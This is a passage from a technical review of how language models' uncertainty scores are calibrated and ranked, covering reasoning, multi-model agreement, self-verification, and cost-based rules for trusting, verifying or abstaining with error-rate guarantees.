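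The same tables show order and values moving in opposite directions within one family of models. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. For token probabilities in the Qwen3 family, it had these effects:

| Parameters | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
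| 4 billion | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.573 | 0.654 |
| 8 billion | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.565 | 0.572 |
| 14 billion | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.595 | 0.700 |
| 30 billion | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.733 |

Ranking improved at every model size except the smallest, while calibration got worse at all six sizes. Tao and colleagues write that post-training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for all three kinds of score, but their own figures for token probabilities contradict this.

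### Hedging words or stated numbers?

Averaged over the 80 models, hedging words had the best ECE and the best AUROC, each about 10% better than the next best score. Much of this advantage comes from weak models, whose failures to follow instructions happened to coincide with wrong answers. For the first version of Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.760 for hedging words and 0.495 for stated numbers. For GPT-4.1, both methods had an AUROC of 0.748, and for DeepSeek-R1, stated numbers did better, with 0.776 against 0.741 for hedging words. Someone using a strong model therefore has little reason to pay for a second model to read the hedging words.

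Repeated sampling did even better on the larger models. For Qwen3-32B, agreement measured using ten extra responses per question had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for the best score from a single response.

Ranking quality also depended on the subject. The AUROC for hedging words was more than 10% higher on average in maths, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

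### Long answers with exact labels

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a long answer can contain a few errors among many correct items. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark for finding those errors. Its main results cover six tasks, including multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and writing the complement of a DNA sequence. Each prompt has only one right output, which a program computes, so the labels need no human or model judge. The tasks contain 1,748 prompts and about 54,800 items, such as single matrix entries. The researchers tested 55 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.6.

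One study tested how well uncertainty scores ranked single items and lines, such as whole rows of a matrix. Scores from token probabilities ranked both better than the models' own judgments of their answers did. Lines were clearly easier to rank than items. Among items from the same answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so their scores were of little use for finding the errors in a particular answer.

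One likely reason is that confidence did not fall as errors accumulated. Accuracy was lower late in an answer than early on, and the ECE of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to over 0.5 near the end, which suggests that the models stayed confident while their accuracy fell. If 15% of the earlier items were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. An experiment tested whether early errors cause later ones by editing the earlier items in DNA answers and having the models write a later item again. Replacing right items with wrong ones lowered the chance of a right item by 23 percentage points on average, and correcting wrong ones raised it by 12.

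The labelling rule, which counts an item as right only if it matches the reference at the same position, may also contribute. If a model leaves out one item, the later ones all move up a place and mostly count as wrong, even if they would otherwise be right. Token probabilities may not reflect this. When the researchers allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task.

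Lines may be easier to rank partly because they differ in length. The score that ranked best was the sum of the token log probabilities, which falls with every extra token. Longer lines also have more room for errors. A user could get some of the same information by counting the items in each line.

### Why pooling makes ranking look better

An AUROC calculated from all items together can be high even if the scores can't separate right from wrong within any answer. In this invented example, a model writes two answers of 100 items each:

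| Answer | Right items | Wrong items | Uncertainty of every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 30 | 70 | 0.6 |

Within each answer all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. Pooling the answers gives 120 right and 80 wrong items, which make 9,600 right-wrong pairs. In 6,300 of these, the right item comes from the easy answer and the wrong one from the hard answer, so the right item has the lower uncertainty. In 300 pairs the wrong item has the lower uncertainty, and the remaining 3,000 are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81.

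The score indicates which answer is hard but not which of its items are wrong. With more answers, the pooled figure depends even less on ranking within answers. If a test has 300 answers of equal length, at most one pair in 300 consists of two items from the same answer.

SALT reports both versions, calling the pooled one macro-AUROC and the within-answer one micro-AUROC. The pooled version suits someone looking for likely errors across many outputs, while someone deciding which parts of one long output to check needs the within-answer version.

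Short answers raise a similar problem. On an exam that mixes maths and law, a score that reflected only the difficulty of the subject would have an AUROC above 0.5, but it wouldn't help a user who asks only legal questions.

### Better calibration, worse ranking

The SALT researchers also tested histogram binning on a large scale. They set 5, 10 or 100 bins on one part of the data and applied them to the rest. This gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared but lowered the AUROC. The same thing happened to the ten answers when binning created ties.

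For the paper's other results, the researchers used whichever method worked best for each measure. A model's reported ECE and AUROC can therefore come from two different versions of its scores, and a user may not be able to get both at once.

### Does reasoning help or hurt ranking?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Tao et al. and the SALT researchers both found that reasoning made models more accurate and lowered their ECE, but they disagree about its effect on ranking.

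Tao and colleagues tested eight Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and on. The AUROC rose in 22 of the 24 comparisons of a model and a score. These are four of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, off → on | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53% → 77% | 0.654 → 0.808 | 0.691 → 0.783 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% → 83% | 0.700 → 0.809 | 0.704 → 0.750 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% → 84% | 0.688 → 0.791 | 0.689 → 0.733 |
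| Qwen3-235B | 73% → 88% | 0.704 → 0.761 | 0.727 → 0.778 |

Averaged over all reasoning and non-reasoning models in the study, the gain in AUROC was modest.

The SALT paper compares pairs of models with the same architecture and size. It reports that reasoning increased accuracy by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, but reduced AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.61. The paper's appendix gives a much smaller median fall of about 5% for models trained to reason, which would take 0.80 to 0.76. Asking ordinary models to think step by step lowered AUROC by about 2%, and asking reasoning models to do so gave a total fall of 11.6%. All these figures show a fall in AUROC, but its size is uncertain.

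The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Tao and colleagues | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of up to ten options | Write a long structured output |
| What the score ranks | Whole answers | Lines and single items |
| Tokens scored | The response, including an explanation | The final answer only |
| Difference within a pair | Reasoning mode off or on | Often different training as well |

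The choice of tokens could explain much of the conflict. Once a model's reasoning reaches 135, the model only has to copy that number into its final answer, so the probability of the copied tokens can be close to 1 whether 135 is right or wrong. Any uncertainty would have appeared earlier, in tokens that SALT does not score. This can't fully explain the gains in Tao and colleagues' study, though, because the stated numbers also ranked answers better in seven of the eight Qwen3 models.

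Reasoning also changes which answers are wrong. If it mainly corrects high-uncertainty errors, the remaining errors are harder to spot, and the AUROC falls even though no answer has become worse. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, reasoning left fewer errors but made them more consistent, which is some evidence for this effect.

A system can become more reliable overall even when its AUROC falls. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 45% to 80% while its AUROC falls by 23.3%, from 0.75 to 0.575. Its AUGRC, calculated with the formula given earlier, improves from 0.21 to 0.09 because the model makes far fewer errors.

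To settle the question, researchers could run the same models on both kinds of task with reasoning off and on, without changing the weights. They would need to score the same outputs by the probabilities of the final answer, the probabilities of the whole response, and the stated confidence. If reasoning worsened the ranking only for the final-answer probabilities, copying would be the likely cause. Researchers should also report how many responses never reached an answer, and compare the two modes' AUROCs using only the questions both got wrong and the same set of right answers.

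### When several models agree

Repeated samples from one model can repeat the same mistake, so researchers have also used agreement between different models to measure confidence. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the same problems once. The panel's answer was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of models that gave that answer.

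| Questions | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage when all four agree | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition maths) | 56.7% | 26.7% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
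| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 425 problems and wrong on only two. All 16 of its unanimous answers on AIME were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. On GPQA, 20 of 26 answers were right, and the Wilson interval is also wide, from 58% to 89%.

Unanimous errors occur when all the models are wrong and give the same wrong answer. Liu derives how often this should happen from the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. For M models, with k = 1/ρ − 1,

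share of unanimous errors = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1.

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. If four models are each right half the time and their errors are independent, they will all be wrong on 6% of questions. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, which raises this to 26%. If s is 0.75, the four models agree on the same wrong answer for about 8% of all questions, and looking for disagreement cannot reveal those errors.

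The formula assumes a single popular wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, it predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions, but the true figure was 14%. A version that allows several popular wrong answers predicted 15.5%. Both versions need a labelled sample to measure their inputs.

Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families.

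The results for GPQA and MMLU-Pro may exaggerate the shared errors, because the accuracies are surprisingly low. Tao and colleagues measured 78.4% on MMLU-Pro for an older DeepSeek chat model. Even if that figure left out 17% of the model's responses and all of those were wrong, its accuracy would have been about 65%, compared with the panel's 45.8%. In another of Liu's tests, Qwen3-235B answered each MMLU-Pro question 12 times, and for 51% of the questions the grader marked none of the 12 answers right. Either the questions were posed in an unusually hard form or the grader rejected many right answers.

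Liu checked the six unanimous errors on GPQA by hand and found that two were right answers in a different format. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the reference gave the same quantity per gram. The other three look more like shared mistakes. In one, all four models made the same wrong assumption about a particle accelerator and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536. The 76.9% and 70.2% figures are therefore uncertain estimates of how reliable unanimous answers are.

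A panel can also give more accurate answers but be worse at ranking them by reliability. On AIME 2024, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from single models, matched for average accuracy. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate, but the AUROC of their agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Agreement among one model's samples was therefore a better guide to which of its answers to trust. The test had only 30 problems, and the AUROCs for the two methods were calculated on different sets of right and wrong answers.

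### Asking a second model to read the answer

Running four models on every question takes a lot of compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model only to read the first model's answer, which takes less compute than writing one because the second model processes the whole answer in one pass.

The second model assigns a probability to each token of the answer. The score, called perplexity, averages these probabilities in the same way as the token-probability score in the first section, but then takes the inverse of the average instead of subtracting it from one. A high perplexity means that the second model gave the answer's tokens low probabilities on average. In one example, Llama 3 8B confidently stated that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave "1942" a low probability.

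On MMLU, an older and easier exam than MMLU-Pro, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Perplexity did better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. The largest gain in the main results, from 0.503 to 0.896, came when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3 7B. The difference in the two models' accuracy on MMLU was unrelated to the AUROC, so the second model didn't have to be much stronger.

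The results on trivia questions were mixed. On TriviaQA with a supporting passage, Llama 3 8B's own perplexity had an AUROC of 0.885, while the perplexity Qwen2.5-7B assigned to Llama's answers had an AUROC of only 0.772. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gorbett and Jana also note that having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers gives a higher AUROC but takes much more computation.

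### Asking a model to check itself

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested self-verification on five models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Each model chose the option with the highest average log probability and was then asked, in a second prompt, whether that answer was correct.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, option probabilities | AUROC, self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
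| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well label it as true when asked again, which would explain the weaker results on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama was more likely to label its wrong answers as true than its right ones.

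The wording of the self-verification prompt also affected the results. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, self-verification had an AUROC of 0.548 with one wording and 0.620 with another, compared with 0.611 for the option probabilities. The comparison also depends on how those probabilities are calculated. On TruthfulQA, summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them often gave a better ranking than self-verification, without a second prompt.

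Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, similarly found that the best method depended on the task in three models that answer questions about sound recordings. Self-verification and semantic entropy generally ranked answers better than token probabilities on tests of understanding and reasoning. On tests with questions about sounds that weren't in the recording or questions that had no answer, the best method varied with the model and the test.

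### Clinical questions

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 medical exam questions from eleven specialties. They compared the model's stated confidence, semantic entropy from ten samples, and two scores based on token probabilities. The models wrote long answers that ended by choosing an option, so the researchers could group the samples by that choice.

Semantic entropy had the best combination of AUROC and ECE, and it worked well even for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. Most scores computed from a single response did poorly on both measures. Neither reasoning models nor models trained on medical text consistently estimated uncertainty better than general models, although the reasoning models were often the most accurate.

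A single figure for all medical questions hid large differences between specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B answered 93% of clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of those on speech and language pathology. All ten models scored between 27% and 35% in that specialty, where guessing among four options would give 25%. They may all have scored low because the questions are unusually hard or because some reference answers are wrong. Calibration and ranking also varied by specialty and by type of question, so a hospital would need to test a score on the kinds of question its staff ask.

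### Which models the findings cover

The studies tested models of very different ages and sizes:

| Study | Most recent or capable models tested |
|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Qwen3-235B |
| SALT | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.6 |
| Liu | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 |
| Gorbett and Jana | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3 7B |
| *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
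| Kuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3 |
| Testoni and Calixto | DeepSeek-R1-70B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 |

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The results for small models are the least likely to apply to them, because some of those results arose when the models failed to follow instructions. SALT's main scores would also be hard to compute for newer closed models that no longer return token probabilities.

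## How does a ranking become a rule for trusting, verifying or abstaining?

A good ranking shows which answers to doubt first, but not where to stop trusting them. That cut-off depends on how bad each outcome is, which is the starting point of Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of L, abstaining has a loss of s, and a right answer has no loss. An answer with error probability u then has an expected loss of uL, so the system should answer when u is below s/L and abstain when u is above it. If L is 10 and s is 4, the cut-off is 0.4.

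### Adding a check

Users can often check a doubtful answer instead of giving it up. Suppose a check costs v and never makes a mistake, and the user has no answer if the check fails. There are then three options:

| Action | Expected cost | With L = 10, s = 4, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | uL | 10u |
| Verify | v + us | 1 + 4u |
| Abstain | s | 4 |

Verifying has a lower expected loss than trusting when u is above v/(L − s), and a lower expected loss than abstaining when u is below 1 − v/s. With these values of v, L and s, the system should trust an answer when u is below 1/6, verify it when u is between 1/6 and 3/4, and abstain when u is above 3/4.

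If the system uses the uncertainty of each of the ten answers as its error probability, it trusts answers 1 to 3, verifies 4 to 9 and abstains on 10. The three trusted answers are all correct and add no penalty. The six checks add 6, and the three wrong answers they find add 3 × 4 = 12. Abstaining on answer 10 adds 4, for a total penalty of 22.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Three-way rule | 22 |
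| Verify every answer | 26 |
| Trust every answer | 40 |
| Abstain on every answer | 40 |

Checking is worthwhile for some answers only if its cost, v, is below s(1 − s/L), which is 2.4 here. Above that, the rule reduces to Chow's single cut-off between trusting and abstaining. A check that misses some errors is worth using on fewer answers. If it misses 20% of wrong answers, the cut-offs move to 0.21 and 0.58, so the system trusts more answers and abstains on more.

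Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that two cut-offs give the lowest penalty when the scores are calibrated. Their penalties differ slightly from the ones used here, because the paper assigns none for rejecting a wrong answer. They also show that even with calibrated scores, the system will have to check nearly everything unless the scores are often close to 0 or 1, a property they call sharpness. For example, the constant uncertainty of 0.40 from the first section is perfectly calibrated, but it puts all ten answers between the two cut-offs, so the system verifies every one, for a total penalty of 26.

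### The same order with different values

Replacing each confidence x with 0.9 + 0.1x keeps the answers in the same order but divides every uncertainty by ten. All ten uncertainties are now below 1/6, so the system trusts every answer and the cost rises from 22 to 40. Dividing the cut-offs by ten as well, to 1/60 and 0.075, brings the cost back to 22. A ranking can therefore support the three-way rule if its values are calibrated, or if someone fits the cut-offs to that particular score using labelled answers.

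Franc and colleagues prove that a single cut-off on the error probability is optimal for three aims: the lowest expected cost, the largest coverage within a maximum error rate, and the lowest error rate at a minimum coverage. Answers exactly at the cut-off may need to be accepted or rejected at random. Any score that puts the answers in the same order as the error probability works equally well once its cut-off is known. If the coverage is fixed, for example because staff have time to check only 20% of the answers, the cut-off can be set from the scores alone, without labels. Setting it for a target error rate or a set of costs requires labels or calibrated values.

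Calibrated uncertainty values can also be used to predict the error rate without labels. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes this relation for the optimum rule, known as Chow's rule. If the system accepts answers 1 to 6, their average uncertainty of 0.20 gives a predicted error rate of 20%, and one of the six (17%) is wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. That paper proposes a separate cut-off for each class and tests the method on remote-sensing images.

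Stated confidences from language models often resemble the squeezed scores. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.5, list the facts needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each. The system answered only if the average rating reached a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 lowered average coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and raising it to 0.90 lowered coverage to 87.6%. Şenol treats the cut-off as a setting to tune, not as a probability.

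Şenol counts about 69% of the abstentions at 0.90 as lost value. If this means the model would otherwise have been right, the withheld answers had an error probability of about 0.31. With the costs above, verifying such an answer costs about 2.2, trusting it costs 3.1 and abstaining costs 4, so verifying these answers would have been better than withholding them.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers and letting it decide whether to answer doesn't ensure that it abstains when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, a penalty of λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then scores at least as well as abstaining, on average, only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or 0.9 for a penalty of 9. The models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty was far larger than the reward. It is safer to have a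 separate program compare the model's confidence with this cut-off.

### Fitting a cut-off

To fit a cut-off, a developer labels a sample of answers, calculates what each candidate cut-off would have cost, and keeps the cheapest. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) does this for software that either routes a support ticket or defers it to a person. These were the average costs per ticket for a simple classifier based on word frequencies:

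| Lowest confidence accepted | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on the fitting data | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.477 | 0.537 | 0.654 |

The study chose 0.6 and then tested it once on separate tickets. Without a separate test, the cost would look too low, because the search tends to pick cut-offs that happen to suit the sample. In the ten-answer example, with the best pair of cut-offs, the system would also abstain on answer 9, which is incorrect, and the cost would fall from 22 to 21. There is little reason to expect the same reduction on new answers.

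### Guaranteeing the error rate

Some users have no exact costs but want a limit on how often accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the limit is 10% and a developer has labels for 400 answers. In this invented example, the last two columns give 95% upper confidence bounds on the true error rate, calculated by two methods:

| Uncertainty cut-off | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
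|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| 0.4 | 400 | 48 | 12% | 15.0% | 18.1% |

A system with a true error rate above 10% could easily make only 24 errors in 300 answers, so the developer should not choose 0.3 on the observed error rate alone. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) instead chooses the largest cut-off whose upper bound on the error rate is within the limit. Here the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a cut-off of 0.2. With the Hoeffding bound, no cut-off passes, so the method reports that the limit is unattainable.

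The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low, 5% here. It is easy to calculate, but the added margin is the same however low the error rate is. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate that would produce this few errors or fewer with probability at least δ. It uses the exact binomial distribution and is never looser than the Hoeffding bound.

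Neither method requires calibrated scores. A useful ranking is enough, because the labels determine the cut-off.

Testing several cut-offs makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem therefore divides δ by the number of candidate cut-offs, which must be fixed in advance. With four candidates, the Clopper–Pearson bound for the 0.2 cut-off rises from 8.3% to 9.6%, and the cut-off still passes.

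*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the division by accepting a cut-off only if every stricter one passes too. The search starts at the strictest cut-off and stops at the first failure. It can choose a bad cut-off only if the first one whose true error rate is too high passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The search also has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough answers. One that accepts a single right answer has an upper bound of 95% on its error rate, which would end the search immediately. For a limit of 10%, the first cut-off has to accept at least 29 answers, even if all of them are right.

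In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou use the undivided δ but keep the largest passing cut-off even if a smaller one failed. Neither their theorem nor COIN's argument covers this combination. Their results still show how the method behaves in practice. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, where 16.3% of all its answers were wrong, over 100 random splits into fitting and test data:

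| Error limit | Splits with no valid cut-off | Answers accepted | Error rate on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 0 | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| 15% | 0 | 84.5% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 0 | 100% | 16.3% |

A cut-off found by the search can still exceed the error limit, because the guarantee covers the whole procedure, including runs that find no cut-off. For Vicuna-13B on another set of questions, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a cut-off for a 5% limit, and their average test error rate was 5.5%. When a limit is nearly unattainable, the splits that produce a cut-off tend to be those whose fitting data contained unusually few errors.

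Wang and colleagues report that COIN kept more of the right answers than conformal alignment, an earlier method. The Clopper–Pearson version kept up to 40 percentage points more on TriviaQA, and the Hoeffding version kept 44 points more in one test on commonsense questions. Part of these gaps may come from the scoring, which counted a trial as keeping nothing if its test error rate exceeded the limit. This penalises conformal alignment because that method controls the error rate only on average. The scoring would also explain why the Hoeffding version kept 92% of right answers in the commonsense test while the Clopper–Pearson version kept 79%, which would otherwise be impossible because the Hoeffding bound is looser and can't accept more answers.

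These guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. They apply to the accepted answers as a whole, so the error rate on one subject can be far above the limit. They also cover only the errors that the grader marks as errors. Both papers marked TriviaQA answers right if their text was similar enough to the reference, and such labels can be unreliable.

Strict limits can also leave most of the work to people. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study from a legal AI company, tested a system that predicts court rulings and refers doubtful cases to a lawyer. The system was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided alone, and its unreviewed errors made up 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it decided only about one case in six alone.

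### Confident errors and strict limits

A cut-off can't remove errors that have the same uncertainty score as the safest answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such errors when Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions. Its semantic entropy was zero for a large group of answers, some right and some wrong. Even the strictest cut-off accepts the whole group, so tightening the cut-off can't bring the error rate among accepted answers below the group's.

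One remedy is a correctness probe, a small model trained on the language model's internal states. The probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. Combining the probe's score with the entropy score raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.844 to 0.910. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% at a useful coverage, but combined scores could.

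Phillips and colleagues also measured how far the error rate on test questions was from the chosen limit, averaged over limits from 5% to 30%. They set each cut-off where the observed error rate met the limit, without an upper confidence bound. The table averages their results for four models, in percentage points:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 18.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 |
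| Token probabilities and probe | 6.2 | 15.8 | 52.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 8.4 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| Semantic entropy and probe | 5.3 | 15.6 | 49.4 |

The probe helped token probabilities on all three datasets, but it helped semantic entropy only on TriviaQA. For semantic entropy, the results show an improvement in only 5 of 12 model-dataset pairs, although Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with these scores consistently improves control of the error rate.

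The MedicalQA results are weak evidence about safety because the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, and a system that abstained on every question received the same score as one that answered them all. Each test set also had only about 150 questions, and all the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer or different confident errors.

### Should the model learn to abstain?

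Instead of applying a cut-off afterwards, developers can train a model to say "I don't know". To compare the two approaches, Terven and colleagues use a single measure of utility. For a required confidence τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns nothing. The average per question is

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

Utility is positive only if the fraction of given answers that are correct exceeds τ. With Chow's costs, τ is 1 − s/L, and L times the utility is the saving per question compared with always abstaining. If L = 10 and s = 4, τ is 0.6. The ten-answer system would give answers 1 to 5, which have confidence above 0.6, and one of them is wrong. Its utility is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.6) = 0.10, a saving of 1 per question.

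Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 2,000 trivia questions with τ set to 0.65 and then 0.85. The table gives results over both settings, so the formula doesn't apply directly to its rows.

| Method | Coverage | Risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the required confidence in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four versions trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Cut-off on the model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
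| Cut-off on a trained selector's confidence | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

The selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judges whether an answer is right, let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. The untrained model did worse than always abstaining, which is further evidence that models don't apply a cut-off well when they are just told what it is.

A model trained to abstain may also give better answers, which makes it hard to tell whether it has learned to judge its own reliability. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing methods at the same coverage. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 25 of which it used to get wrong, and corrects 4 of its other errors. It now makes 11 errors in 70 answers, or 16%. A cut-off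 that withheld 30 of the original answers, 25 of them wrong, would leave 15 errors in 70, or 21%, so the whole difference comes from the 4 corrected answers.

The pattern was much the same with TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstaining. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, the original models had got 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained wrong. The figure was similar for a cut-off on semantic entropy, at 84.6%, but only 59.5% for one on token probabilities. The rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

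Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and then applied a cut-off to a probe's score. These are the average error rates at the coverage of each abstention-trained model:

| Training method | Abstention-trained model | Original model with semantic entropy cut-off | Accuracy-trained model with probe cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
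| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

The comparison with TruthRL is close. Accuracy training with a probe had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. All the average advantage came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where the error rate was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was lower by 0.3 points.

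The stronger argument for a cut-off is that users can move it. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining the model shifted its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same accuracy-trained model with different cut-offs, but they would have little control over how often a TruthRL model abstains. All three models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models still need testing.

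### When the questions change

A cut-off fitted on one set of questions can fail on another even if the ranking is equally good. On the ten answers, accepting those with uncertainty up to 0.40 keeps five of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones, so 17% of accepted answers are wrong. If the questions get harder and only 30% of answers are right, but the scores of right and wrong answers keep the same distributions, the AUROC is still 0.83. The system then accepts right answers to 25% of all questions and wrong answers to 17.5%, so 41% of accepted answers are wrong.

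Calibrated values are affected in the same way. When accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the odds that an answer is right shrink by a factor of 3.5 at every score, so a confidence of 0.90 should become 0.72. This correction is easy if the new accuracy is known, but it fails if the harder questions also change how the scores are distributed among right or wrong answers.

Terven and colleagues tested such a change by fitting everything on TriviaQA and applying it to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The selector ranked NQ-Open answers much better than the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648). But at a required confidence of 0.65, only 54% of accepted answers were right. Average utility was −0.012, so always abstaining would have been better. After the label corrections described earlier, utility was −0.004, and its 95% interval included zero.

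A wrong assumption about the base rate can harm calibration much more than ranking, as it did in Saka's legal study. One method combined Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the paragraphs in each case using a formula that assumed 90% of cases involved a violation, although only 50% of those in the test sample did. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.830 to 0.816, but the ECE rose from 0.158 to 0.457, which Saka attributes to the mismatch.

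One remedy is to keep adjusting the cut-offs while the system is in use. A system that checks only doubtful answers can't detect when its trusted answers start to go wrong. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) therefore also checks a small random share of the answers that its rule accepts or rejects. The result doesn't change the decision already made, but it helps set later cut-offs.

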